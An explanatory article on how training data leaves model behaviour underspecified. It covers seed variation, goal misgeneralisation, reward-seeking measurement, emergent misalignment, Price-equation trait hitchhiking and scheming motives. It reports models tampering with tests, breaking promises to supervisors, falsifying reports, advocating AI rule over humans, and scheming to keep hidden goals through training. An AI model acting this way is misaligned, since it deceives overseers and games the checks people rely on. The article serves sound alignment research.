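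All the models went through the same phases. Early in training, the probability a model assigned to a word depended mostly on how common the word was. Later it followed the frequency of pairs of words, then of longer sequences. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the 18 models' predictions for individual words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between models of different designs. Michaelov and colleagues took the test sentences from web pages and excluded any that had appeared in the training data, so the models had not memorised them.

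These findings are compatible with the spread that D'Amour and colleagues found, because the two sets of results concern different behaviour. Mao and colleagues compared predictions on the training images and on test images from the same source. Similarly, a language model's training signal directly tests how well it predicts the next word of ordinary web text. Even on that task, a correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variation in one model's predictions unexplained by another's, and this could include differences in rare situations.

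The order of the phases is a better example of a trait that the loss doesn't test but that still turns out the same across training runs. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts at each step, so a model could reach the same final loss by learning in a different order. But word frequencies are easy to learn and reduce the loss on nearly every sentence, so the model learns them early whatever the random seed.

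Other untested traits appear in every run but vary in strength. All the BERT models in the gender experiments had associations that matched the employment statistics to some extent, because the text they had learned from contains those associations. The strength of the match depended on the seed. Similarly, every ResNet-50 was bad at recognising pixelated images, but how bad depended on the seed. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that a behaviour is the intended one. The average over many runs measures what the data and the network's design determine, and the spread measures what they leave open.

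### Sixty runs without an outside criterion

In all these experiments, the runs being compared share the same training signal. An October 2026 experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed this shared signal. It consisted of 60 training runs of Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, all using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most prompts were about the model itself, such as whether it has feelings or poses a danger, and others were moral dilemmas.

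After each answer, the model received a follow-up prompt to choose a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria given, and the training program used that number as the answer's reward. In half the runs, the prompt was a plain request for a grade. In the other half, it included a statement that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so the model gained nothing directly from rating generously.

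The training method, GRPO, can turn small differences in ratings into large changes. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The usual version of GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. If fifteen answers get an 8 and one gets a 9, the 9 is almost four standard deviations above the average, so the update strongly reinforces that answer. The same weights produce the answers and the ratings, so each update can also change how the model rates later answers.

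The 60 models ended up with different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings, while others declared love for the universe or loyalty to the Communist Party. At least one produced strings of hyphenated words, and another filled its answers with praise for their quality, claiming they deserved "a full Band 10/10". Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions claimed to be the rival model Llama-3, and one claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China. Each model's answers were mostly consistent across questions.

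This extreme case differs from underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it. Their models had to give the same right answers in training but could differ elsewhere. Zhong's runs had no right answers, and the source of the reward changed along with the model, so each run soon had a different training signal. The result shows how much chance differences in sampling can change a model when no external signal corrects it. It provides little evidence about how much models would differ under a fixed reward.

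Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and notes that most of its design choices were not tested separately. The work therefore can't show whether the variety came from the self-rating, the wording of the questions, the small model or the details of training. Zhong also warns against taking the claims about consciousness at face value. Many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so a yes to "are you suffering?" may mean nothing.

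A reward that comes from the model does not always make runs diverge. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning, rewarded answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. With prolonged training, models learned to give the same stock answer to every question, because identical answers always match the majority. Every run can find this strategy because it is obviously the best one for that reward, whereas a request for a number from 0 to 9 has no obvious best strategy.

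The result also depends on the starting model. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes reinforcement learning that discouraged two models from identifying themselves as language models, without specifying what they should be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B took on the character of a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B took on a wider range of characters, mostly from the rural American working class. The reward did not specify religion or nationality for either model, so Mistral presumably converged so strongly because of which human characters it was already most likely to produce.

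### Keeping more than one model

If a training procedure can return many models, engineers may do better to keep several than to pick one at random. They can average the models' predictions and treat disagreement between models as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. D'Amour and colleagues caution that averaging doesn't guarantee good results on stress tests, because some of the models may be bad. Carefully choosing a single model can work better if someone knows which behaviour to check, but a stress test covers only the differences its designers thought of.

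In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to image classifiers that keep adjusting after deployment. Given blurred images without correct labels, for instance, such a classifier adjusts some of its weights to lower the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions. In five runs of an existing method, the final entropy was nearly the same, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given the second-lowest accuracy.

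Shamsi and colleagues instead adjust several copies of these weights at once, adding a penalty when the copies become too similar, and then combine the copies' predictions. The penalty that worked best discourages the copies from responding to the same features of an image. The method improved accuracy by between 1 and 4 percentage points, a modest gain compared with the 12 points that separated the best and worst single runs.

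Models can also supply one another's training signal. In *Co-RL*, Li (2026) trained groups of models that share no weights and reward each other's answers, to avoid the collapse that can occur when a model rewards itself. Groups with models of different families and sizes, given differently worded versions of the same problems, made fewer mistakes in common and kept more varied behaviour. They improved by 3.0% to 8.6% on average on seven text benchmarks, without being given correct answers during training. Varying only the seeds would have given less protection, because models that start from the same pre-trained weights inherit the same errors.

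## Experiments that separate goals which agreed during training

Retraining a model with new seeds can reveal that the data left a behaviour unconstrained, but it doesn't show which rule the model learned instead of the intended one. To study that, researchers deliberately choose two goals that require the same behaviour throughout training, train a model, and then put it in a situation where the goals conflict.

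In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran such an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which the program being trained, or agent, earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that ran to the end earned as much as one that looked for the coin. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

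The CoinRun agent's behaviour is a case of goal misgeneralisation, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines as competently pursuing an unintended goal on inputs outside the training distribution. The agent still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, whereas the image classifiers that failed on pixelated photographs got worse at their task. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, so a faulty reward does not explain its error.

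Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in about 2% of levels was enough to make the agents much more likely to go for the coin. The failure depended on a nearly perfect correlation between the coin and the end of the level, which the experimenters had built in. The experiment shows what an agent can learn when its training data fit two goals, but not how often this happens with ordinary training data.

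Rohin Shah and colleagues described several more cases in the same year. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. During training, it was accompanied by an expert that always took the right route, so following the expert earned the full reward. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the partner and kept receiving penalties.

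### Shape, colour and training history

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents mostly chose the gem, apparently because they relied more on colour than on shape. In 2023 Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and traced the preference to the colour channel (red, green or blue) that an agent used to detect its goal. They also found that changing only the random seed could change the preference, so one training run is weak evidence of a general bias towards colour.

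Brown and Young varied the goals more systematically. Their agents learned to move through small mazes to reach an object: a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then continued training copies of each agent on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 108 agents in total. They tested every agent in 276 new environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training. For each pair, they ran each agent through 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first.

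These agents had never seen two objects at once during training, so the reward did not constrain how they would choose between them. Their choices still followed an orderly pattern. Brown and Young gave each agent a score for every object, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one object over the other. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of the pairs that were not used to fit them.

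Shape generally had more influence than colour, the reverse of what results from Langosco's maze agents had suggested. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. An agent that had first learned to pursue one object continued to value that object's features after training on another. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more strongly but learned little about the new feature.

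Brown and Young built a small mathematical model that explains all of these patterns. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its shape and colour. Training on a goal raises the values of its two features until they add up to a fixed amount, and the more noticeable feature gets more of the increase.

Suppose the fixed amount is 5 and shapes gain value four times as fast as colours. Training on blue crosses from zero gives "cross" a value of 4 and "blue" a value of 1. If the next goal is a red cross, it is already worth 4 because of its shape, so training adds only 1, of which "cross" gets 0.8 and "red" gets 0.2. "Blue" stays at 1. If this agent must then choose between a blue ring and a red ring, their values differ by 0.8, and the model predicts that it will choose the blue ring about 69% of the time, although red was the colour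 of its most recent goal.

In the model, each stage of training moves the underlying variables to the nearest point where the current goal is worth the fixed amount, as gradient descent does with the weights of a linear model. The value training gives a new object depends on how similar it is to the goal, and more noticeable features count for more. In the full model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another, as happened in the experiments.

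Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with a single stage of training, and it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order explains fairly little of the difference between agents. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent with a single seed. The averages over many agents are probably reliable, but given the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, any individual agent might have turned out differently with another seed.

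### Pleasing the user or pleasing the grader

A similar ambiguity arises when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning. The model can earn a high reward by doing what users or developers want, or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that, which is called reward-seeking. Both strategies produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards what users or developers want.

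Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives examples of each without the other. A well-known agent in a boat-racing game was reward hacking when it went round in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that refrains from cheating on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, although it behaves as intended.

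In CoinRun, adding a few levels that separated the two goals corrected most of the problem, because the reward in those levels followed the intended goal. This remedy does not work for reward-seeking. When the grader and the user disagree about an answer, the reward follows the grader by definition, so training on such cases favours reward-seeking. If engineers improve the grader until it always agrees with the user, seeking reward and serving the user become indistinguishable again.

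Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore separated the strategies after training. They changed what a model treated as true about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed. To do this, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and training manuals that described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on this information. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt might not have worked, because a capable model may treat the statement as false or detect a test.

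If a model reads documents saying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and then starts to write them, it might be seeking reward or it might have inferred that users like them. OpenAI, whose researchers took part in the work, notes in its own account that the documents could also make list comprehensions more salient. Højmark and colleagues dealt with both problems by making two copies of the model. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions and users who prefer ordinary loops, and the second's reversed these preferences.

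If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the first and second copy use list comprehensions, the measure is

R₁ − R₂

A positive result means the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means it sides with users. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted the two shares to log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a share p) before subtracting. This makes it easier to compare a rare habit with a common one.

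To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which of these a version had been trained to please. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. This exception makes a single measurement harder to interpret than a change between two versions of a model.

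They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. This run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so its checkpoints were not the publicly released o3. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models on documents about coding style and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, models from later checkpoints followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, the leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear for short Python problems but uncertain for some of the more complicated tasks.

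Another experiment set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding job only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
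| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the grader's preference from honesty to completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. In some cases, both preferences appeared in the late checkpoint's written reasoning, and the model followed the grader's.

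Training that rewards cheating also increased reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that tampered with the tests for its own code. On short Python tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for this version. The differences were smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 2 points for the original model and 15 for a similar version.

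The o3 results are good evidence that this run made the model more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints remembering the documents better, and found that none fit the results adequately. But the checkpoints all come from one run of one model, and the tasks are short. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make traits like this one spread.

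The first reported attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 failed. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. A researcher using the name vigji (2026) described the attempt on 4 December 2026 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* The post's full title ends with the answer "No", which is more definite than this kind of null result allows. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurement worked. They warned that when the method finds nothing in a new model, the model may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have had their intended effect.

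Reinforcement learning does seem to make Olmo more alert to tests. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two versions of Olmo that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* (2026), the version with more training mentioned being tested about twice as often. This does not contradict vigji's result, because a model can detect a test without aiming to satisfy the grader. So far, the trend across training has appeared in one large commercial run but not in one open model, and nobody knows which is more typical.

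### A narrow rule and a broad one

The training data can also leave open how widely a rule applies. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers containing security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a small set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers recommended that AI should rule over humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

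Two rules fit those 6,000 examples. The narrow one is to write insecure code when asked for code, and the broad one is to act against the user's interests. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour hardly appeared. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehaviour, which apparently also depended on what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

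The two-weight model suggests how narrow data can produce a broad rule. Let g be a weight that makes advice worse on every subject, and m a weight that makes it worse only in medicine. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice requires g + m = 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent brings each to 0.5, and advice about money becomes half as bad as the medical advice. The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 1, fits equally well, but gradient descent does not reach it from zero unless the data include good advice on other subjects. If pre-training has already made the general feature stronger than the medical one, g ends above 0.5.

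In such a model, the effect on a new question depends on how much that question has in common with the training questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found this pattern in real language models. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, money or sport, in 12 combinations of model and data set. They tested these models on 822 user prompts that a malicious assistant could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They then ran the training and test prompts through each model as it was before fine-tuning, and used its activations (the numbers it computes internally) to measure how far each test prompt lay from the average of the training prompts.

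The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The distances come from the original model, so they can help predict where misbehaviour will appear before any fine-tuning is done. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harm, because Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result.

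The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short programs, and insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. For instance, a question about favourite music became a request for a function that returns a favourite kind of music. Models trained on the code versions gave misaligned answers less often, with an average drop of 52.5%. The test questions were conversational, so they were closer in form to the advice versions.

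Li and colleagues dispute the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. They argue that the effect of fine-tuning fades as questions get further from the fine-tuning data, whereas a model prompted to play an evil character misbehaves at any distance. This rules out a complete and permanent change of character, but not a persona that appears more readily when a question resembles the fine-tuning data.

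Researchers have also looked for the broad rule inside the network. In 2025 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice developed similar patterns of activations, and that removing the pattern reduced the misbehaviour. They measured similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Li and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.77 between models trained on bad medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made it misbehave more often. Misalignment can therefore involve at least two different internal changes, and a method that corrects one may make the other worse.

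Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different training settings could lead the model to the narrow rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* they report trying 29 schedules for how the size of the training steps changed over time, using one model and one set of narrow data. None produced a model that fitted the narrow data at least as well and behaved better elsewhere. This suggests that the bias towards the broad rule does not depend on one particular setting. But every run started from the same model, and a different starting point might lead to the narrow rule.

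Emergent misalignment can also depend on superficial details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once. When the answers were made similar in length without changing their meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Some apparently broad changes in behaviour may therefore reflect cues, such as length or format, that happened to distinguish the good examples from the bad ones.

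### Rewarding good behaviour in one field

If bad behaviour trained in one field can spread to others, good behaviour might too. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., June 2026) tested this with invented conversations about subjects such as health, law, business and engineering. Each conversation called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or willingness to accept correction, and had its own criteria for scoring the answer. In one, a user asks about a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier, and the assistant should withdraw the claim because nobody can verify it.

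These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement-learning data for one model, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model had the same starting point and amount of computation, but trained only on standard data. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran both models on 53 evaluations that others had built independently, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

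Some of those evaluations cover the same fields as the training conversations, so the researchers also trained a model whose extra 5% came only from health. It improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in code and of deceptive reasoning. Another model, trained without conversations about health or science, improved on health evaluations. Both models could have earned the same reward by learning a rule that applied only in the training fields, but what they learned applied more widely.

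What the two models learned is less certain. A model's scores would rise if it behaved better, but also if it had a better sense of what graders look for. The training rewarded answers that met written criteria, and many safety evaluations use similar criteria. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker can do well on alignment evaluations for this reason. Less cheating on coding tasks is somewhat better evidence of good behaviour than a good answer to a question about values, but a model may also refrain from cheating because it suspects a test. Applying the contrastive method to the two models would help distinguish these explanations.

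The beneficial-trait experiment is closer to ordinary training than the others, because the new examples made up only a twentieth of a varied mixture. Betley's model was fine-tuned only on insecure code, so no example contradicted the broad rule. Companies usually train their models on many kinds of task at once, and an example from one field can rule out a bad generalisation from another. Emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on a single bad data set is therefore weak evidence about how often a normal mixture would produce it.

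Experimenters also have to decide in advance which goals to separate. Langosco and colleagues knew that the end of the level was the alternative to the coin because they had arranged for the two to coincide. In ordinary training, many other features may coincide with the intended goal, and nobody has a list of them. Even the contrastive method compares only the parties that its documents mention. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence the model more than the grader does.

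## Traits that change although the reward does not target them

Rewarding correct answers can also make a model more flattering or long-winded if its correct answers already have more of these traits than its wrong ones. In 1970, George Price published an equation that biologists can use to calculate such side effects exactly. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a training step.

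### The Price equation for a training step

A training step raises the probability of some of the answers a model could give to a set of prompts and lowers that of others. If an answer has probability P before the step and P′ after it, its probability has changed by a factor of ω = P′/P. Each answer also has a score s on some trait, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The model's trait level T is the average score, E[s], weighted by the probability of each answer.

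After the step the average is E[ωs′], where s′ is the answer's new score, because multiplying P by ω gives P′. The change is therefore

ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s] = (E[ωs] − E[s]) + E[ω(s′ − s)]

The new probabilities must add up to 1, so ω averages 1. That makes the part in the first brackets equal to the covariance of ω and s, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Writing Δs for s′ − s gives the Price equation:

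ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

Biologists call the covariance the selection term and E[ωΔs] the transmission term, which accounts for differences between offspring and their parents. The transmission term is zero for traits visible in the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits inside the network, because training may change the internal numbers that go with a given answer.

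Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answers | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the trait | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, without it | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, with the trait | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Wrong, without it | 30% | 0.8 | 24% |

The share of answers with the trait rises from 50% to 52%, although the training step does not take the trait into account, because 60% of correct answers have it, compared with 40% of wrong ones. If every later step also depends only on whether answers are correct, the share approaches 60% as accuracy approaches 100%.

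Soubki and colleagues simulated this with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They kept the reward the same, based only on an answer's quality, and varied how strongly an unrewarded trait was correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. Whether a trait is neutral therefore depends not only on the reward function but also on which qualities go together in the model before training.

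Their example from nature, the long-tailed widowbird, is a poor choice. Females prefer males with very long tails, and when Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails in 1982, those males mated more successfully. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* long tails, so the tail is more than the mere correlate of fitness they take it to be. Belyaev's tame foxes, which they also mention, are a better example.

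### Wrong hints and internal features

To test the equation on a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. A control version of the training data had no hints. The other versions included hints, such as a remark that another person had suggested D, and these were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version.

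After training, each model answered 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, to measure how often its answer followed the hint. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained without hints or with hints that were right at most 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The change calculated with the Price equation, averaged over three seeds, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every version.

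A hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a guess, so a model that is bad at arithmetic can earn more reward by following hints. In Sober's sense, there was selection for following hints, although the reward function did not mention them. The model also learned to follow wrong hints, because a model that can't do the sum can't tell which hints are wrong. Following hints counts as hitchhiking under Soubki and colleagues' definition, which covers any trait that changes through selection without being an explicit target of the reward. This is wider than the usual biological definition, in which a hitchhiking gene contributes nothing to its own spread.

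How to prevent a trait depends on whether it earns reward or is only correlated with success. A trait that earns reward will keep returning until engineers change the training tasks, for instance by making the hints no better than guesses. If the trait is only correlated with success, it may disappear from the results once engineers break the correlation. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait. This could work in either case, but only for traits that somebody has thought to measure.

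Soubki and colleagues' other experiment tracked traits inside a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. From the 32,768 features in one layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, they chose 15: the five most positively correlated with reward, the five most negatively correlated, and five controls with almost no correlation. They then trained the model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps, changing only the later layers. This kept the features for any given answer fixed, so the transmission term stayed at zero.

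Features positively correlated with reward generally rose, those negatively correlated with it generally fell, and the controls stayed near their starting levels overall. The changes that the Price equation gave for each step correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. The equation is true by definition, so it always holds when the probabilities before and after a step are known exactly. The result therefore shows that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the equation's terms accurately, which is useful for monitoring but does not test a theory of why traits change.

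The equation also cannot be used to forecast anything, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge. Computing ω for a step requires the model that results from the step. Extrapolating from an early covariance would have failed in their experiment, because the features stopped changing after three to five steps while the model kept improving on the problems.

The covariance also includes the effects of chance. If random noise in the weights made a model more flattering, flattering answers would have become more probable, and the selection term would be positive. Flattery would then be a hitchhiker by Soubki and colleagues' definition, even though it had only drifted. Repeated runs with different seeds can separate the two causes, because hitchhiking tends to move a trait in the same direction across seeds, while drift does not.

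### Forecasts from prevalence and advantage

Forecasting a trait requires an assumption about future values of ω. The simplest is that answers with the trait keep the same advantage throughout training. If a share p of answers has the trait, and their average ω exceeds that of the other answers by a, the covariance is ap(1 − p). In the worked example, answers with the trait average 1.04 and the others 0.96, so the covariance is 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.02, as before. Treating training as continuous and keeping a constant gives the replicator equation:

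dp/dt = ap(1 − p)

A forecast then requires only the trait's prevalence p before training and its selective advantage a. The odds that an answer shows the trait grow exponentially. With an advantage of 0.08 per step, a trait that starts in 1% of answers reaches half of them after about 57 steps. A trait that starts a hundred times rarer, in 0.01% of answers, needs about 115 steps, only twice as many.

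The assumption of a constant advantage suits traits that themselves earn reward, but it can be badly wrong for a hitchhiker. In the worked example, the replicator equation predicts that the trait will spread to nearly all answers. The trait actually stops spreading at 60%, because its advantage disappears once there are no wrong answers left to replace.

Training can reinforce only the answers that the model produces, so a very rare trait may never be reinforced. Each run in the hint experiment drew 12,800 answers, so a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have had about a 12% chance of appearing at least once. Schaper and Louis's rare RNA shapes failed to evolve for the same reason. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning works largely by selecting among strategies that the model learned in pre-training, and that it can select different strategies for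 different problems. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how small early differences can also grow, so that the starting model strongly affects the result.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides evidence that starting prevalence matters, but also shows where the replicator account fails. The models played a game in which a familiar tool, a key, usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in the earlier training data was a switch, reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible strategy. When switches were much rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the old preference for the key and did worse than no training at all.

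In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This was possible because a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so success with the hammer under some rules raised its probability under others. It would be impossible if every situation had its own separate probability. How often the model tried the hammer at a decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether switching had become common in the run as a whole was a much better predictor.

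### Motives that earn the same reward

A trait can also be a motive, such as wanting to satisfy the grader. AI safety researchers have proposed a behavioural selection model to predict which motives training will produce. In this model, a system's decisions result from many cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

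A coding agent's reward might be the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. If some of the tests contain mistakes, an agent motivated to write correct code gets less reward than one motivated to pass every test. So even a small flaw in the reward works against the intended motive.

An agent can earn the highest possible reward with several different motives. It might want reward for its own sake. It might be doing what researchers call scheming, where it wants something in the distant future and seeks reward now so that training leaves this goal in place until deployment. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits, each suited to some of the tasks. If all three produce the same behaviour in training, the reward cannot favour one over another, although they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards.

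Other influences then determine which of these motives a model develops. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might make scheming more likely. But a schemer needs extra reasoning to work out why reward serves its goal, and narrow habits take less reasoning than either scheming or wanting reward. Pre-training on human writing may also make some motives far more available than others. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments against one another for a real training run.

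How well a motive earns reward can also depend on what the agent is able to do, even if the reward function stays the same. Suppose an agent wants to raise the reward recorded in a log file. As long as its best method is to pass the tests, this motive earns as much reward as wanting reward itself would, and training strengthens it. If the agent becomes able to edit the file without changing the reward used in training, the motive can lead it to edit the file instead of passing the tests, which earns less reward.

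### Varied training and general strategies

*Physics of RL* turns part of this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Let p be the probability that an AI reasons about its grader on a given task, G its average reward when it does, and H its average reward when it relies on habits specific to that task. Its expected reward is

R = pG + (1 − p)H

The skill gap is G − H. Training raises p when the gap is positive, but G and H also improve with practice, each only when the AI uses the corresponding approach. If grader reasoning is rare at first, the task-specific habits get nearly all the practice and may close the gap before grader reasoning becomes common.

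Adding more kinds of task can reverse the outcome. If learning to think about the grader on one task makes an AI more likely to do so on others, each new task reinforces that strategy further, but not habits that work on only one task. *Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of training environments at which reward-seeking wins. In its simulations, critical diversity plotted against starting probability gives a roughly straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

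A rough calculation assumes that the probability p of grader reasoning and the habits change at the same basic rate, that G stays at 0.8 while grader reasoning is rare, and that H starts at 0.5 and improves. It also assumes that any increase in grader reasoning carries over completely to every other task. With N tasks, gradient descent then raises a small p at a rate of about Np²(G − H). Reward-seeking grows rapidly before H catches up with G only if N exceeds roughly 1.2 divided by the starting value of p, which is 120 tasks for a starting probability of 1% and 1,200 for 0.1%.

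This result depends heavily on the assumptions that grader reasoning gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific habits do. The model also leaves out the possibility that practice with those habits makes an AI better at satisfying the grader. Readers of *Physics of RL* raised other objections. One wanted the model to include the effort of learning and using each skill. Another noted that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with reward-seeking, is also useful on many tasks. The post presents the model as a source of hypotheses and proposes to test them by training language models in which experimenters can set the skill gap and measure how well each strategy carries over.

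In December 2026 Apollo Research introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in a paper by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare explanations that they could previously argue about only in words. The team tested it on several models and reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

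One reason to expect this is the way training updates are divided among tasks. Suppose a model receives 10,000 updates. If they are split evenly over 10 kinds of task, each task-specific habit gets 1,000 updates, and if they are split over 100 kinds, it gets only 100. In both cases, all 10,000 updates can reinforce a strategy that helps on every task. The same argument applies to good general strategies, such as checking one's work or doing what the user asked, if they earn reward on most tasks. More varied training therefore favours general strategies, but which one the model learns depends on the reward and the starting model.

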